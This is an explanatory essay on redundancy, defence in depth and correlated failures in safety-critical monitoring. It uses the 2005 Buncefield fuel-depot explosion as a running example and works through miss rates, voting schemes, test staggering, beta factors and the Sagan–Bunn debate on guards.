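# Redundancy and defence in depth in safety-critical monitoring

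## What redundancy and defence in depth mean

Redundancy means providing more than one way to perform a function, so that the function survives if one of them fails. Defence in depth means arranging protective measures in successive layers, each there to cope with the failure of the layer before it. Engineers rely on both in nuclear power stations, fuel depots, aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. Both ideas apply to monitoring, which means noticing that something dangerous is happening and raising an alarm or acting on it. Defence in depth began as a military strategy, and *Challenges in Defence in Depth and I&C architectures* (Tommila and Papakonstantinou, 2016) dates its arrival in nuclear safety to the early 1970s.

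The vocabulary has never been consistent. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety Classification for I&C Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) compared the glossaries and rules of 17 regulators and standards bodies and counted 43 terms for 11 closely related concepts. It found no concept that all 17 defined in the same way. Readers therefore need to check what "independent" or "diverse" means in a safety argument before accepting a claim that depends on the word.

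### A tank with two monitors

A storage tank fills with petrol from a pipeline. A gauge measures the level and sends it to a screen in the control room, where an operator watches it and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full enough. A separate switch near the top of the tank sounds an alarm if the petrol reaches it.

The operator with the gauge is the primary monitor, the person or system assigned to detect the hazard and on which the safety argument mainly relies. The high-level alarm is a second monitor because it checks for the same hazard while the primary monitor is working. Each is a channel, a complete path from sensing the hazard to raising an alarm or acting on it. The operator's channel includes the gauge, its cable, the computer, the screen and the operator's attention, and a failure at any point disables the whole channel.

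A monitor can miss a hazard that is present or raise a false alarm about one that is not. Adding equipment usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If either channel alone can stop the delivery, fewer overfills get through, but more deliveries are stopped unnecessarily. The British Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the same trade-off for pressure-relief valves. Adding a second valve in parallel makes it more likely that at least one will open when needed, but also more likely that one will open when it should not.

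The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators of major accident hazards, describes a real tank similar to this one, Tank 912 at an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. Supervisors watched its gauge, and it had an independent high-level switch that was also supposed to close the pipeline valves automatically. At 03:05 on 11 December 2005 the gauge reading froze while petrol kept arriving. The switch did not respond either. By 05:37 petrol was running out of the roof vents, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded soon after 06:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday.

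### Having one property without the others

ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) defines redundancy as providing alternative equipment, identical or different, so that any one item can perform the function "regardless of the state of operation, or failure, of any other". The last condition is the hardest to meet. Tank 912's gauge had three alarms, set at a level the supervisor could choose, a "high" level and a "high-high" level. They would look like three protections on an equipment list, but all three relied on the same gauge reading. When the gauge froze below the lowest alarm level, none of them could sound.

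Diversity means performing the same function by different means to reduce the risk of common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from one shared cause. The safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists differences in working principle, operating conditions, manufacturer and design team as contributing to diversity. A reactor that shuts down when either pressure or temperature reaches a set limit has diversity of function, because pressure and temperature are different physical signs of trouble.

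Physical separation, which ONR calls segregation, puts distance or a barrier between components so that a fire or flood reaches only one of them.

People use the word "independence" in two senses. In the engineering sense, two channels are independent if the operation or failure of one does not affect the other, so they share no power supply, signal or computer. In the statistical sense, they are independent if knowing that one has missed a hazard does not change the probability that the other has missed it too. Two channels can be independent in the first sense but not the second. If one technician sets up both from the same wrong table of tank heights, they will miss the same hazards even though they share no parts. Calculations need statistical independence, which a wiring diagram cannot show.

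Suppose someone proposes another channel for the tank, in addition to its gauge and operator. Each proposal below has some of these properties but lacks another.

| Proposed channel | What the pair has | What it lacks | What defeats the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second gauge of the same model, across the roof, with its own cable and power | Redundancy, separation | Diversity | A residue that makes that model stick |
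| A switch of a different type, with its cable in the gauge's cable tray | Redundancy, diversity | Separation | A fire in the tray |
| A switch of a different type, across the roof, on the gauge's power supply | Diversity, separation | Independence, and redundancy if the power fails | Loss of that supply |
| A switch of a different type with its own power and cable, under the same maintenance crew | Redundancy, diversity of equipment, separation | Statistical independence | A mistaken procedure that the crew applies to both |
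| A switch of a different type, with an alarm that sounds only if the gauge also reads high | Diversity, separation | Redundancy against misses | A failure of either one |

ONR sorts the shared weaknesses that cause such joint failures into four kinds: functional (a common service such as electricity), spatial (a common location), inherent (a common working principle) and human (a common error in design, manufacture, operation or maintenance). It also tells its inspectors not to accept several lines of identical equipment alone as an adequate demonstration of redundancy.

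### Surviving any one failure

Designers need a test they can apply to a drawing before failure data exist. The usual test is the single-failure criterion, which requires the function to survive the failure of any one component. The American nuclear design rules, as published by CustomsMobile, define a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. Several failures caused by one occurrence count as a single failure, so the design has to survive a fire that burns through both redundant cables.

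The test is easy to run on the tank. The function is to stop the filling before the petrol overflows.

- Strike out the gauge, and the high-level alarm still sounds.
- Strike out the switch, and the operator still sees the level rise.
- Strike out the operator, and both channels are gone, because the alarm rings only in the control room and needs somebody there to act on it.
- Strike out the inlet valve by letting it jam open, and neither channel can stop the flow.

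So the tank has two monitors and fails the criterion twice. The fix is to let the switch close a second valve automatically. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) contains a similar recommendation, that operators of such depots fit automatic overfill prevention that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauging.

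Regulators require redundancy only in some cases. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) expects at least two redundant means, and compliance with the criterion, for faults within the design basis, the set of faults that a plant must be shown to withstand. It expects the same where the safety systems together may fail no more than once in every 100 to 10,000 times they are needed. For a fault outside the design basis, where a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse is tolerable, it accepts one good-quality channel.

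The criterion gives only a yes or a no, so it does not distinguish a valve that jams every month from one that jams once in a century. It also covers only the failure of one component while everything else works, and a real system may already have other faults.

### Failures that nobody sees

ONR counts a component as failed from the moment it can no longer function, whether or not anyone needs it at the time. Some failures are obvious when they happen. If a control-room screen goes dark, someone repairs it the same day. An unrevealed failure is found only when somebody tests the component or when the hazard arrives. Standby equipment is especially prone to unrevealed failures, since a high-level switch above the petrol, for example, looks the same whether or not it works.

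The switch on Tank 912 had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the installers left the padlock off and seem to have thought it was an anti-tamper device. Without it, the lever either stayed in the inoperable position after each periodic test or was free to drop into it, so a test meant to reveal a faulty switch could disable a working one. The only new failure that night was the gauge freezing, because the switch, which was the second monitor, was already inoperable.

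The gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December, so anyone who counted the failures could have seen that it was unreliable. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, but nobody established why it kept sticking. On the night of the accident, the flat reading was available on the only screen in use, but that screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when a steady level contradicted the filling data, turning an unrevealed failure into a revealed one.

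How much an unrevealed failure matters depends partly on whether the component was credited, meaning that the safety argument relied on it. An uncredited component may help, but no claim depends on it. The Buncefield supervisors sometimes used a small alarm clock in the control room to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full, which made it an uncredited second monitor. The tanker drivers and passers-by who saw the vapour cloud and told the staff were also uncredited monitors, and their warning was the one that got through. It is worse when a credited component is defective. The company stated in its safety report that its bunds, the walls that hold spilled fuel around a tank, complied with industry codes, but several had joints that were neither watertight nor fire-resistant, and they leaked fuel and firefighting foam onto the site roads.

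### Layers, and backups inside a layer

The bunds limit the damage from an overfill but, unlike the gauge and the switch, do nothing to prevent one. Defence in depth arranges such measures in order, first to prevent a fault, then to detect it if prevention fails, to control it before it becomes an accident, and to mitigate the harm if control fails.

The standard statement of defence in depth is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Early reactor designs generally used three levels. Research on severe accidents and the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island led designers to extend the scheme, which now has five. The tank column is a loose analogy.

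| Level | Objective at a nuclear plant | Main means | Rough counterpart at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation | Deliveries planned to fit the free space |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | The operator sees the level running high and diverts the flow |
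| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | The high-level alarm, and the shutdown that follows |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management | The bund holds the spilled petrol |
| 5 | Mitigate the consequences of a large release | Off-site emergency response | Firefighters and evacuation |

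Prevention comes first because a plant behaves predictably in its normal state and generally performs worse outside it, so measures that act late are less certain to work. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) keeps all five levels for small modular reactors, but reports that experience has shown a need for more attention to independence between levels and to mitigation.

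A backup within a layer is easy to confuse with a further layer. A second switch beside the high-level switch is a backup, because it does the same job at the same stage and helps when one switch breaks. The bund is a further layer. It doesn't make the alarm more reliable, but it takes over once the attempt to stop the overfill has failed. It therefore helps even when the plan behind the switches was wrong, for example because someone set them above the level at which the tank overflows. Adding more switches at that height would not help.

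The high-level alarm can count as redundancy, because it backs up the operator in detecting overfilling, or as defence in depth, because the table places it one level further on. ONR classifies such alarms by what they respond to. An alarm is part of the control system if it sounds within the expected operating range and prompts an operator to adjust something. It is a safety system if it sounds when the level has left that range and prompts a safety action. ONR compares a safety system to the net under a tightrope walker, which could be removed without affecting the walk.

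By that test, people can move an alarm from one layer to another through habit, without changing the equipment. The Buncefield supervisors filled tanks by waiting for the gauge alarms, and when space was short they let the level pass "high" and occasionally "high-high" as well. Alarms that could have marked a departure from normal filling had become part of it, and normal filling would have stopped without them.

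### Layers with holes

The best-known illustration of defence in depth comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who drew each defence as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses. If a hazard passes through a hole in one slice, the next slice stops it, unless the holes in all the slices line up and the hazard causes an accident. Reason stressed that real holes open, close and move as equipment wears and people change what they do.

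Buncefield fits the Swiss cheese model well, since the gauge stuck, the switch didn't work and the bund leaked. The model helps explain why an accident needed several failures at once, and helps stop an inquiry from settling on the last person who touched something. But it has no measure of how the holes line up, and it shows the slices as separate objects, as if each had got its holes by chance. At Buncefield one contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and one management failed to follow up the faults in either. The COMAH Competent Authority adds that the unreliable gauge and the often inoperable switch each made the site more dependent on the other, and that nobody in management looked at the two together.

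Suppose the operator misses 1 overfill in 100 and the alarm, taken alone, also misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, about 1 overfill in 10,000 gets past both. If the alarm misses exactly the overfills that the operator misses, 1 in 100 gets past both, and the alarm adds nothing. Reason's drawing would be the same in both cases. They differ in the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the primary monitor's misses that the second monitor also misses. That rate is 1 in 100 in the first case and 100% in the second.

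## Calculating what a second monitor adds

A second monitor makes a difference only when the primary monitor misses. Its value depends on how well it does on those occasions, and the share of hazards that get past both monitors is

joint miss rate = primary monitor's miss rate × conditional miss rate

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two events both happen, and it doesn't assume independence. An analyst assumes independence by replacing the conditional miss rate with the second monitor's overall miss rate, often because the overall rate is the only figure available.

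Suppose the tank operator misses 1% of overfills and a proposed alarm misses 10%. The table uses 10,000 overfills, far more than any tank will have, so that every count is a whole number.

| How the misses overlap | Alarm's misses among the operator's 100 misses | Alarm's misses among the operator's 9,900 catches | Alarm's overall miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 990 | 10% | 0.1% |
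| Alarm misses half of what the operator misses | 50 | 950 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Alarm misses all that the operator misses | 100 | 900 | 10% | 1% |

The alarm's overall miss rate is the same in every row, so testing the alarm alone cannot show which row applies. Estimating the overlap requires other methods, which the next section covers.

Adding the alarm multiplies the number of missed overfills by c, the conditional miss rate. This is a tenfold cut in the first row, a twofold cut in the second and no cut in the third. An alarm that misses fewer overfills overall can therefore be a worse second monitor. For example, an alarm that misses only 1% of overfills, but half of those the operator misses, leaves a joint miss rate of 0.5%, while the alarm that misses 10% independently of the operator leaves 0.1%.

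When c is 50%, halving the operator's miss rate would achieve as much as adding the alarm, perhaps more cheaply. In *Rethinking Redundancy Design Guidelines in the Power Industry*, published in Power Magazine, Kris Hahn of a maintenance consultancy argues for improving existing components before adding backups. Airlines once needed four engines to cross the Atlantic and now use two, because engines improved. Hahn adds that when a component works 90% of the time, putting more than two in parallel gains little. A third independent component would still cut failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and whether that gain is small depends on the hazard.

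To decide whether the alarm is worth having, the site also needs to know how often the hazard arises and how often the alarm stops a safe delivery. Suppose 1 delivery in 1,000 is heading for an overfill, and the alarm mistakenly stops 1% of the others. In a million deliveries, the operator misses 10 overfills. The alarm catches 5 of them if c is 50%, or 9 if the misses are independent, and stops about 10,000 safe deliveries either way. That is about 2,000 interrupted deliveries per overfill prevented in the first case and 1,100 in the second. Both figures look acceptable for petrol, but for a tank of water the difference might decide whether the alarm is worth having.

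### Combining alarms

When several channels monitor the same hazard, a designer has to choose how many must agree before the alarm sounds. The table assumes that the channels are independent and that each misses a hazard with probability m = 1% and raises a false alarm with probability f = 1%.

| Alarm sounds when | Probability of a miss | At 1% | Probability of a false alarm | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
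| The only channel reports | m | 1% | f | 1% |
| Either of two reports (one of two) | m² | 0.01% | 2f − f² | 1.99% |
| Both of two report (two of two) | 2m − m² | 1.99% | f² | 0.01% |
| At least two of three report (two of three) | 3m² − 2m³ | 0.03% | 3f² − 2f³ | 0.03% |

A one-of-two group misses only if both channels miss, and a two-of-two group misses if either does. A two-of-three group misses if at least two channels miss. If channels miss independently, each with probability m, adding the probabilities for the three possible pairs gives 3m². This sum includes the case where all three channels miss once for each pair, so two of those three counts must be subtracted, giving 3m² − 2m³. In general, a group that needs k of its n channels to report misses when at least n − k + 1 of them miss. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives the binomial formula for any k and n.

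One-out-of-two voting, where an alarm from either monitor triggers action, is the right choice when a miss is far worse than a false alarm and acting on a false alarm is safe. Stopping a petrol delivery is one example.

A two-of-two system, which raises an alarm only when both channels detect a hazard, misses about twice as many hazards as one channel alone, so protection against misses is not a reason to use it. It makes sense where acting on a false alarm could be disastrous. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a critical study of redundancy in aviation, reports the political scientist Scott Sagan's finding that safeguards and backups in the United States' missile-warning network had given false signals that nearly started a nuclear war.

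Two of three improves on a single channel in both respects, at the price of two more channels. It suits plants where an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and a missed one is dangerous. *A Strategy for Determination of Test Intervals* describes multi-channel voting in the protection systems of pressurised water reactors. A site that already has two of three needs a strong reason to prefer one of two. In the tank's million deliveries, 10 overfills get past the operator. If the channels' misses are independent of the operator's, the change would prevent about 0.002 of those 10 and add about 19,600 false stops, or nearly 10 million stops for each overfill prevented. (Taking a channel out of a group changes all these figures, which matters for the outage decisions discussed later.)

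Frequent false alarms can also cause misses, because people stop believing the instrument. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland 737 shut down the wrong engine before crashing near Kegworth in England. Downer notes that the pilot disregarded the vibration gauges, which showed the mistake, because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable.

Whatever the voting arrangement, it protects only against sensor failures. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Norwegian lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand on the probability that a safety system fails when needed, divides such a system into sensors, logic and the device that finally acts. The system fails if any one of the three fails, so their failure probabilities roughly add. If a single level sensor and the inlet valve each have a 1% chance of failing when needed, the total is about 2%. Adding a second sensor in a one-of-two group reduces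 this to 1.01%. A third would hardly change it, so any further money should go on a second valve.

Like the valve, the logic that counts the votes is a single point of failure. If it fails 0.1% of the time, it contributes three times as much to the system's probability of failure as the two-of-three group it serves. Duplicating it would require something else to decide between the duplicates. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the American aviation regulator on such mechanisms: "they just have to work correctly".

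### Failures that wait for a test

The 1% in these calculations applied equally on every day. Standby equipment is different, because an unrevealed failure becomes more likely the longer the equipment goes untested. Let λ be the rate at which a working channel fails silently and T the time between tests. Just after a successful test the probability that the channel is dead is close to zero. After a time t it is about λt, and by the next test it has climbed to λT. (The exact expression is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost the same while λt is small.) The test then returns it to zero, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. Its average height is half its peak:

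average unavailability = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

A switch that fails once in 50 years on average and is tested every year has λT = 0.02, so it is dead 1% of the time. A working switch can also miss, for example if somebody has set it too high, and the probability of that has to be added to the 1%.

A run of clean tests is weak evidence about the failure rate λ. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that if a component fails twice in a million hours and is tested yearly, it will take about 56 years on average for a test to find it failed. A site with 25 of them should expect a failure roughly every second year, so records from many similar components are much more informative than the record of one.

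λ should include only failures that silence the channel, since a failure that sets the alarm off reveals itself. Torres-Pomales (2015), in *Overview of Risk Mitigation for Safety-Critical Computer-Based Systems*, calls these passive and active failures. Designers can be wrong about which kind to expect. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, pitched upwards on its own after an accelerometer failed. It had a backup, but Downer reports that the designers had assumed a failed unit would put out zero volts, and this one put out a high voltage that confused the computer.

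Testing more often shortens the time a dead channel goes unnoticed, but a channel is usually unavailable during the test too. The formula from MIT OpenCourseWare therefore includes the time lost to testing and repair. If repair is left out and s is the length of a test, the unavailability is about λT/2 + s/T, which is lowest when T = √(2s/λ). If a test takes the tank's switch out of action for four hours, the best interval is about 11 weeks and the unavailability is 0.43%. Yearly testing gives 1.05%, and weekly testing gives 2.4% because the switch spends so much time under test. These figures assume that deliveries continue during the test and that the test does no damage. The second assumption did not hold for the padlocked lever on Tank 912.

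### Testing two channels together or apart

Take two of these switches, each dead 1% of the time with a yearly test. Multiplying their averages suggests that both are dead 0.01% of the time, which is (λT/2)², or (λT)²/4. If the crew tests both on the same day, the true figure is a third higher:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3 = 0.0133%

The difference arises because both switches are most likely to be dead at the same time of year, just before the test. In a simplified case, suppose each switch were certain to work for the first half of the year and had a 2% chance of being dead in the second half. Each would still average 1% over the year. But the chance that both are dead would be zero for six months and 0.04% for the other six, an average of 0.02%, which is twice the result of multiplying the two averages. The shared test schedule is enough to make the switches statistically dependent, even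 though they share no parts and no cause of failure.

The remedy is to stagger the tests, with one switch tested in January and the other in July. At time t in the six months after the first switch is tested, its probability of being dead is λt, while the other's is λ(t + T/2). The average of the product is 5(λT)²/24, or 0.0083%, and the other six months give the same result. Staggering thus cuts the average by 37.5% compared with testing together. It also halves the peak, from (λT)² to (λT)²/2, because the two switches are never both a year past their last test. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), an industry guidance document, also reports that testing together gives a worse result than multiplying the averages, while staggering gives a better one.

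Staggering the tests helps more with common-cause failures. Engineers often write β for the fraction of a channel's failures that affect all the channels at once. If β is 10% and the crew tests both switches together once a year, a shared cause leaves both dead βλT/2 of the time, or 0.1%. This is about nine times the contribution from separate failures. With staggered tests, the crew tests one switch every six months. If they also check the other whenever they find one dead, a shared failure lasts half as long on average, and the 0.1% falls to 0.05%. The 61508 Association recommends this follow-up check and says that with N channels it reduces the common-cause contribution by a factor of N.

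Staggering also makes a crew less likely to repeat the same mistake on every channel in one visit. Downer reports that the engines of a Lockheed L-1011 failed in flight after the same people had checked all three and refitted the oil lines without the O-rings that stop leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

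For larger groups tested together, Lundteigen and Rausand give an average unavailability of λT for a two-of-two group and (λT)² for a two-of-three group, or 2% and 0.04% for switches like these. When they add a β of 10% to a two-of-three example, shared causes account for about seven-eighths of the total unavailability, and a third channel does little to reduce that part.

All of these results depend on λ, which is seldom well known. The 61508 Association says that the same type of component often fails up to three times more or less frequently than the norm, depending on where it is installed. For a pair the error is squared, so the 0.0133% could be anything from 0.0015% to 0.12%. The difference between dividing by three and dividing by four is minor compared with that range. Using the correct divisor is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort, but λ is too uncertain to justify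 reporting the result to three decimal places.

### The case against redundancy

So far the calculation has treated everything except the second monitor as fixed. Critics of redundancy say that adding a monitor changes the rest of the system. Their objections are easiest to compare if the quantity of interest is written out in full:

accidents per year = (hazards per year × primary's miss rate × conditional miss rate) + accidents that the second monitor causes

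The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that redundancy can itself create risk. As Downer summarises him, the Space Shuttle's extensive redundancy made its workings mysterious and unpredictable even to its designers. An added part can also cause damage directly. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

Downer uses aircraft engines to show that adding redundancy can increase risk. In his example, each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can otherwise fly on any one working engine. These rates give a 10% chance of disaster with one engine, 2.8% with two, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four. Beyond two engines, each extra one increases the risk of an explosion more than it reduces the risk of losing all power. The failure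 rates are deliberately unrealistic, but Boeing reached the same conclusion with realistic ones when it gave the 777 two engines.

The same calculation applies to the tank. With c at 50%, the alarm prevents 5 overfills and causes about 10,000 false stops per million deliveries. Suppose each false stop shuts the inlet valve suddenly and can burst the pipeline. If more than 1 false stop in 2,000 leads to an accident as bad as an overfill, the site is safer without automatic closure. Perrow's objection therefore doesn't rule out a second monitor, but anyone who proposes one has to estimate what happens when it acts wrongly.

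Sagan's objections are about people. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned against the rush to put more guards on American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of the argument. Extra components can bring the whole system down through a common-mode error, as when an engine explodes, and an extra guard might be working for the attackers. Guards, unlike mechanical backups, know they have colleagues and may leave the work to them, which Sagan calls social shirking. People who feel safer may also take more risk, which he calls overcompensation.

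In the formula, shirking raises the primary's miss rate and overcompensation raises the number of hazards. The alarm stops being useful when the product of the two has grown by a factor of 1/c. If c is 10%, the product must grow tenfold, which seems unlikely. If c is 50%, it need only double. Suppose an operator who trusts the alarm misses 1.5% of overfills instead of 1%, and the site now runs its tanks fuller and so has 30% more potential overfills. The product has then grown by a factor of 1.95 (1.5 × 1.3), which cancels nearly all the benefit of an alarm with a c of 50%. The more blind spots a second monitor shares with the primary, the more easily shirking and risk-taking can cancel its benefit. Buncefield's supervisors had moved towards relying on alarms in this way, since they filled tanks by waiting for the gauge alarms.

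Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. On the cold night before the launch, four senior managers at the rockets' manufacturer first supported a delay, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. The cold had stiffened both rings. The official inquiry attributed the decision more to pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan more to a culture that had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. People did use the backup as an argument for going ahead, but the case can't show that they would have waited without it.

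Downer also objects to the arithmetic itself. Engineers who can show that a part fails once in 10,000 uses may square the figure and claim one failure in 100 million for a pair, a level that no laboratory test could confirm. People then act on such claims. Before 1982 the aviation industry thought the failure of all four engines on one flight so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any indication of it as an instrument fault. That estimate was much too low, and crews had been taught to disbelieve an alarm that proved true that year, when volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted at a lower altitude, and the crew landed safely.

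### The reply, and the evidence on each side

The reply comes from researchers who study organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Downer relates that Gene Rochlin and colleagues, writing about carriers in 1987, named redundancy as a key strategy of such organisations and criticised managers who cut it for efficiency. On US Navy ships, members of the navigation team have overlapping knowledge and workloads light enough that they can check and help each other. On this view, an organisation can manage shirking, and the number of people watching matters less than whether they have the time and training to watch each other's work.

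Perrow, Sagan and Downer argue largely from accidents and near-accidents, in which redundancy had by definition failed, while the high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records. Neither method includes a comparison of similar sites with and without the second monitor, which is needed to decide whether to add one.

Formal models don't fill the gap, because their results depend on their assumptions. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a published reply to Sagan, shows how much the results can change. Sagan had assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, or by 0.95 in an alternative calculation. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that guards with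 a given effectiveness succeed or fail independently.

| Guards | Sagan: each loses 15 points | Bunn: each keeps 85% | Bunn: each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Going from one guard to two, the step that matters to someone considering a second monitor, helps in every column. After that, the columns diverge. Bunn considers the multiplied version more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and evidently don't find that they collapse at six guards. He adds that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, and a larger force can assign two people to every critical task. But he concedes that no public data showed how strong these effects were.

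Later modelling has the same limitation. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a guard force with Sagan's mechanisms built in. Common-mode errors made security worse as the force grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation alone didn't reverse the benefit of adding guards, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it doesn't measure how much real guards shirk.

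In a reply that Ghaffarzadegan summarises, George Apostolakis, an American risk analyst, doubted that the guards were redundant, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job if the others fail. A second monitor that can raise the alarm alone is redundant in this sense, which limits how far Sagan's numbers apply to monitors. The shirking argument still applies wherever the primary monitor is a person who knows that the second one exists. Experiments on people who share a watch, described later, test this argument more directly.

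The best evidence that redundancy works in practice is the safety record of civil aircraft, which rely on it throughout. Downer accepts that these aircraft generally prove as safe as regulators predict, but he credits this mainly to regulators' insistence that new designs closely resemble old ones with long service records, and much less to the calculations. If he is right, a calculated joint miss rate is most trustworthy when there is already a long record to check it against, and least trustworthy for a new kind of monitor.

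To settle the dispute, Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged to measure how performance changes with the size of the guard force. He noted that guards who know a test is under way will be more careful than usual. Before fitting the alarm, a fuel depot can use its ordinary records to count how often deliveries run close to the limit and how often the operator closes the valve in time. If a year later the alarm is stopping deliveries that the operator used to stop, the operator's miss rate has risen, and the depot can compare the rise with 1/c.

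## Testing whether two monitors fail together

Analysts can estimate the conditional miss rate, c, in two ways. They can list the causes that would defeat both monitors and estimate how often those causes will arise, or they can collect hazards that the primary monitor missed and count how many the second monitor misses too. Counting gives better evidence, but misses are rare, so most safety arguments start from the causes.

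### How one cause reaches both monitors

A shared power supply is the easiest common cause of failure to see. ONR cites the 2011 Fukushima accident, where one event disrupted all the safety systems, however diverse or well separated, and concludes that such systems should not all rely on the same electrical power. Shared sensor data also makes monitors fail together, as it did with the three gauge alarms on Tank 912.

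Fire, flood and heat do the most damage where separate channels run close together. ONR's examples are cable rooms, control rooms and the openings through a reactor's containment wall. Poor maintenance can also spread one problem across a whole site. ONR describes a power station where inadequate inspection and maintenance let a large number of safety systems corrode, some so badly that people debated whether they would still work.

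A shared design can be hard to spot, because switches from two manufacturers may contain the same part. ONR therefore wants operators to show, where practicable, that important components do not come from the same sub-supplier.

An error in a shared specification is even harder to detect. If the specification describes the hazard wrongly, every monitor built from it inherits the error and still passes its tests, because the tests come from the same description. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, reports that the flow substantially exceeded the worst credible case in the earlier risk analysis. Two safety devices sized from that analysis would both have been too small, even if they came from different manufacturers and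 were installed in different places.

This kind of search finds only the causes that somebody thinks of. ONR's approach is to remove known causes and also to use different types of equipment to protect against causes nobody has identified.

### The beta factor

The beta-factor model estimates the joint miss rate from β, the fraction of misses that strike every channel at once, and treats the rest as independent. For two channels that each miss with probability m,

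joint miss rate = βm + [(1 − β)m]²

With m = 1% and β = 10%, the chance that both channels miss from a shared cause is 0.1%. Each channel also has a 0.9% chance of missing independently, so the chance that both do is 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.0081%. The total chance that both miss is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% found by multiplying 1% by 1%. The conditional miss rate, which is the chance that one channel misses when the other has missed, is about 11%.

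Even a β of 1% would roughly double the joint miss rate, to 0.02%. Once shared failures dominate, adding more channels of the same kind hardly helps. A third channel would cut the joint miss rate from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas halving β would cut it to 0.059%. For the same reason, ONR expects a limit on the reliability claimed for any single system, however redundant, typically between 1 failure in 1,000 demands and 1 in 100,000. Where a function must be more reliable than that, ONR expects the designer to consider a second, diverse system.

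The model has two weaknesses for monitoring. First, it assumes that the channels are alike. If shared events cause a tenth of each channel's misses, they account for 0.1% of overfills for the tank operator but 1% for an alarm that misses 10% of overfills, and the same events can't produce both figures. When the monitors differ, it is clearer to estimate c directly. Second, the model treats all the remaining misses as independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

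### Hazards that are hard for everyone

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its reliability calculations assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that writing programs independently does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

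Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose version would fail on input x. If two of them work without any contact, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Write μ for the average of θ over all inputs and σ² for its variance, which measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. Then

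joint failure rate = average of θ² = μ² + σ²

The usual calculation gives the probability that both monitors fail as μ², where μ is the average failure probability across inputs. This is right only when every input is equally hard, so that σ², the variance of the failure probability across inputs, is zero. The full probability is μ² + σ². Dividing it by μ gives the probability that one monitor fails when the other has failed, c = μ + σ²/μ.

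Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Although neither coin affects the other, they land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

The effect is far larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In one of their hypothetical examples, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs, no program fails on almost 99% of inputs, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest ones. These figures imply that a second program would fail on about 3% of the inputs on which the first fails, nearly 150 times its overall failure rate. A majority vote of five programs cuts failures about a hundredfold, but would cut them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently.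 Voting can even do harm, because when more than half of programs would fail on an input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

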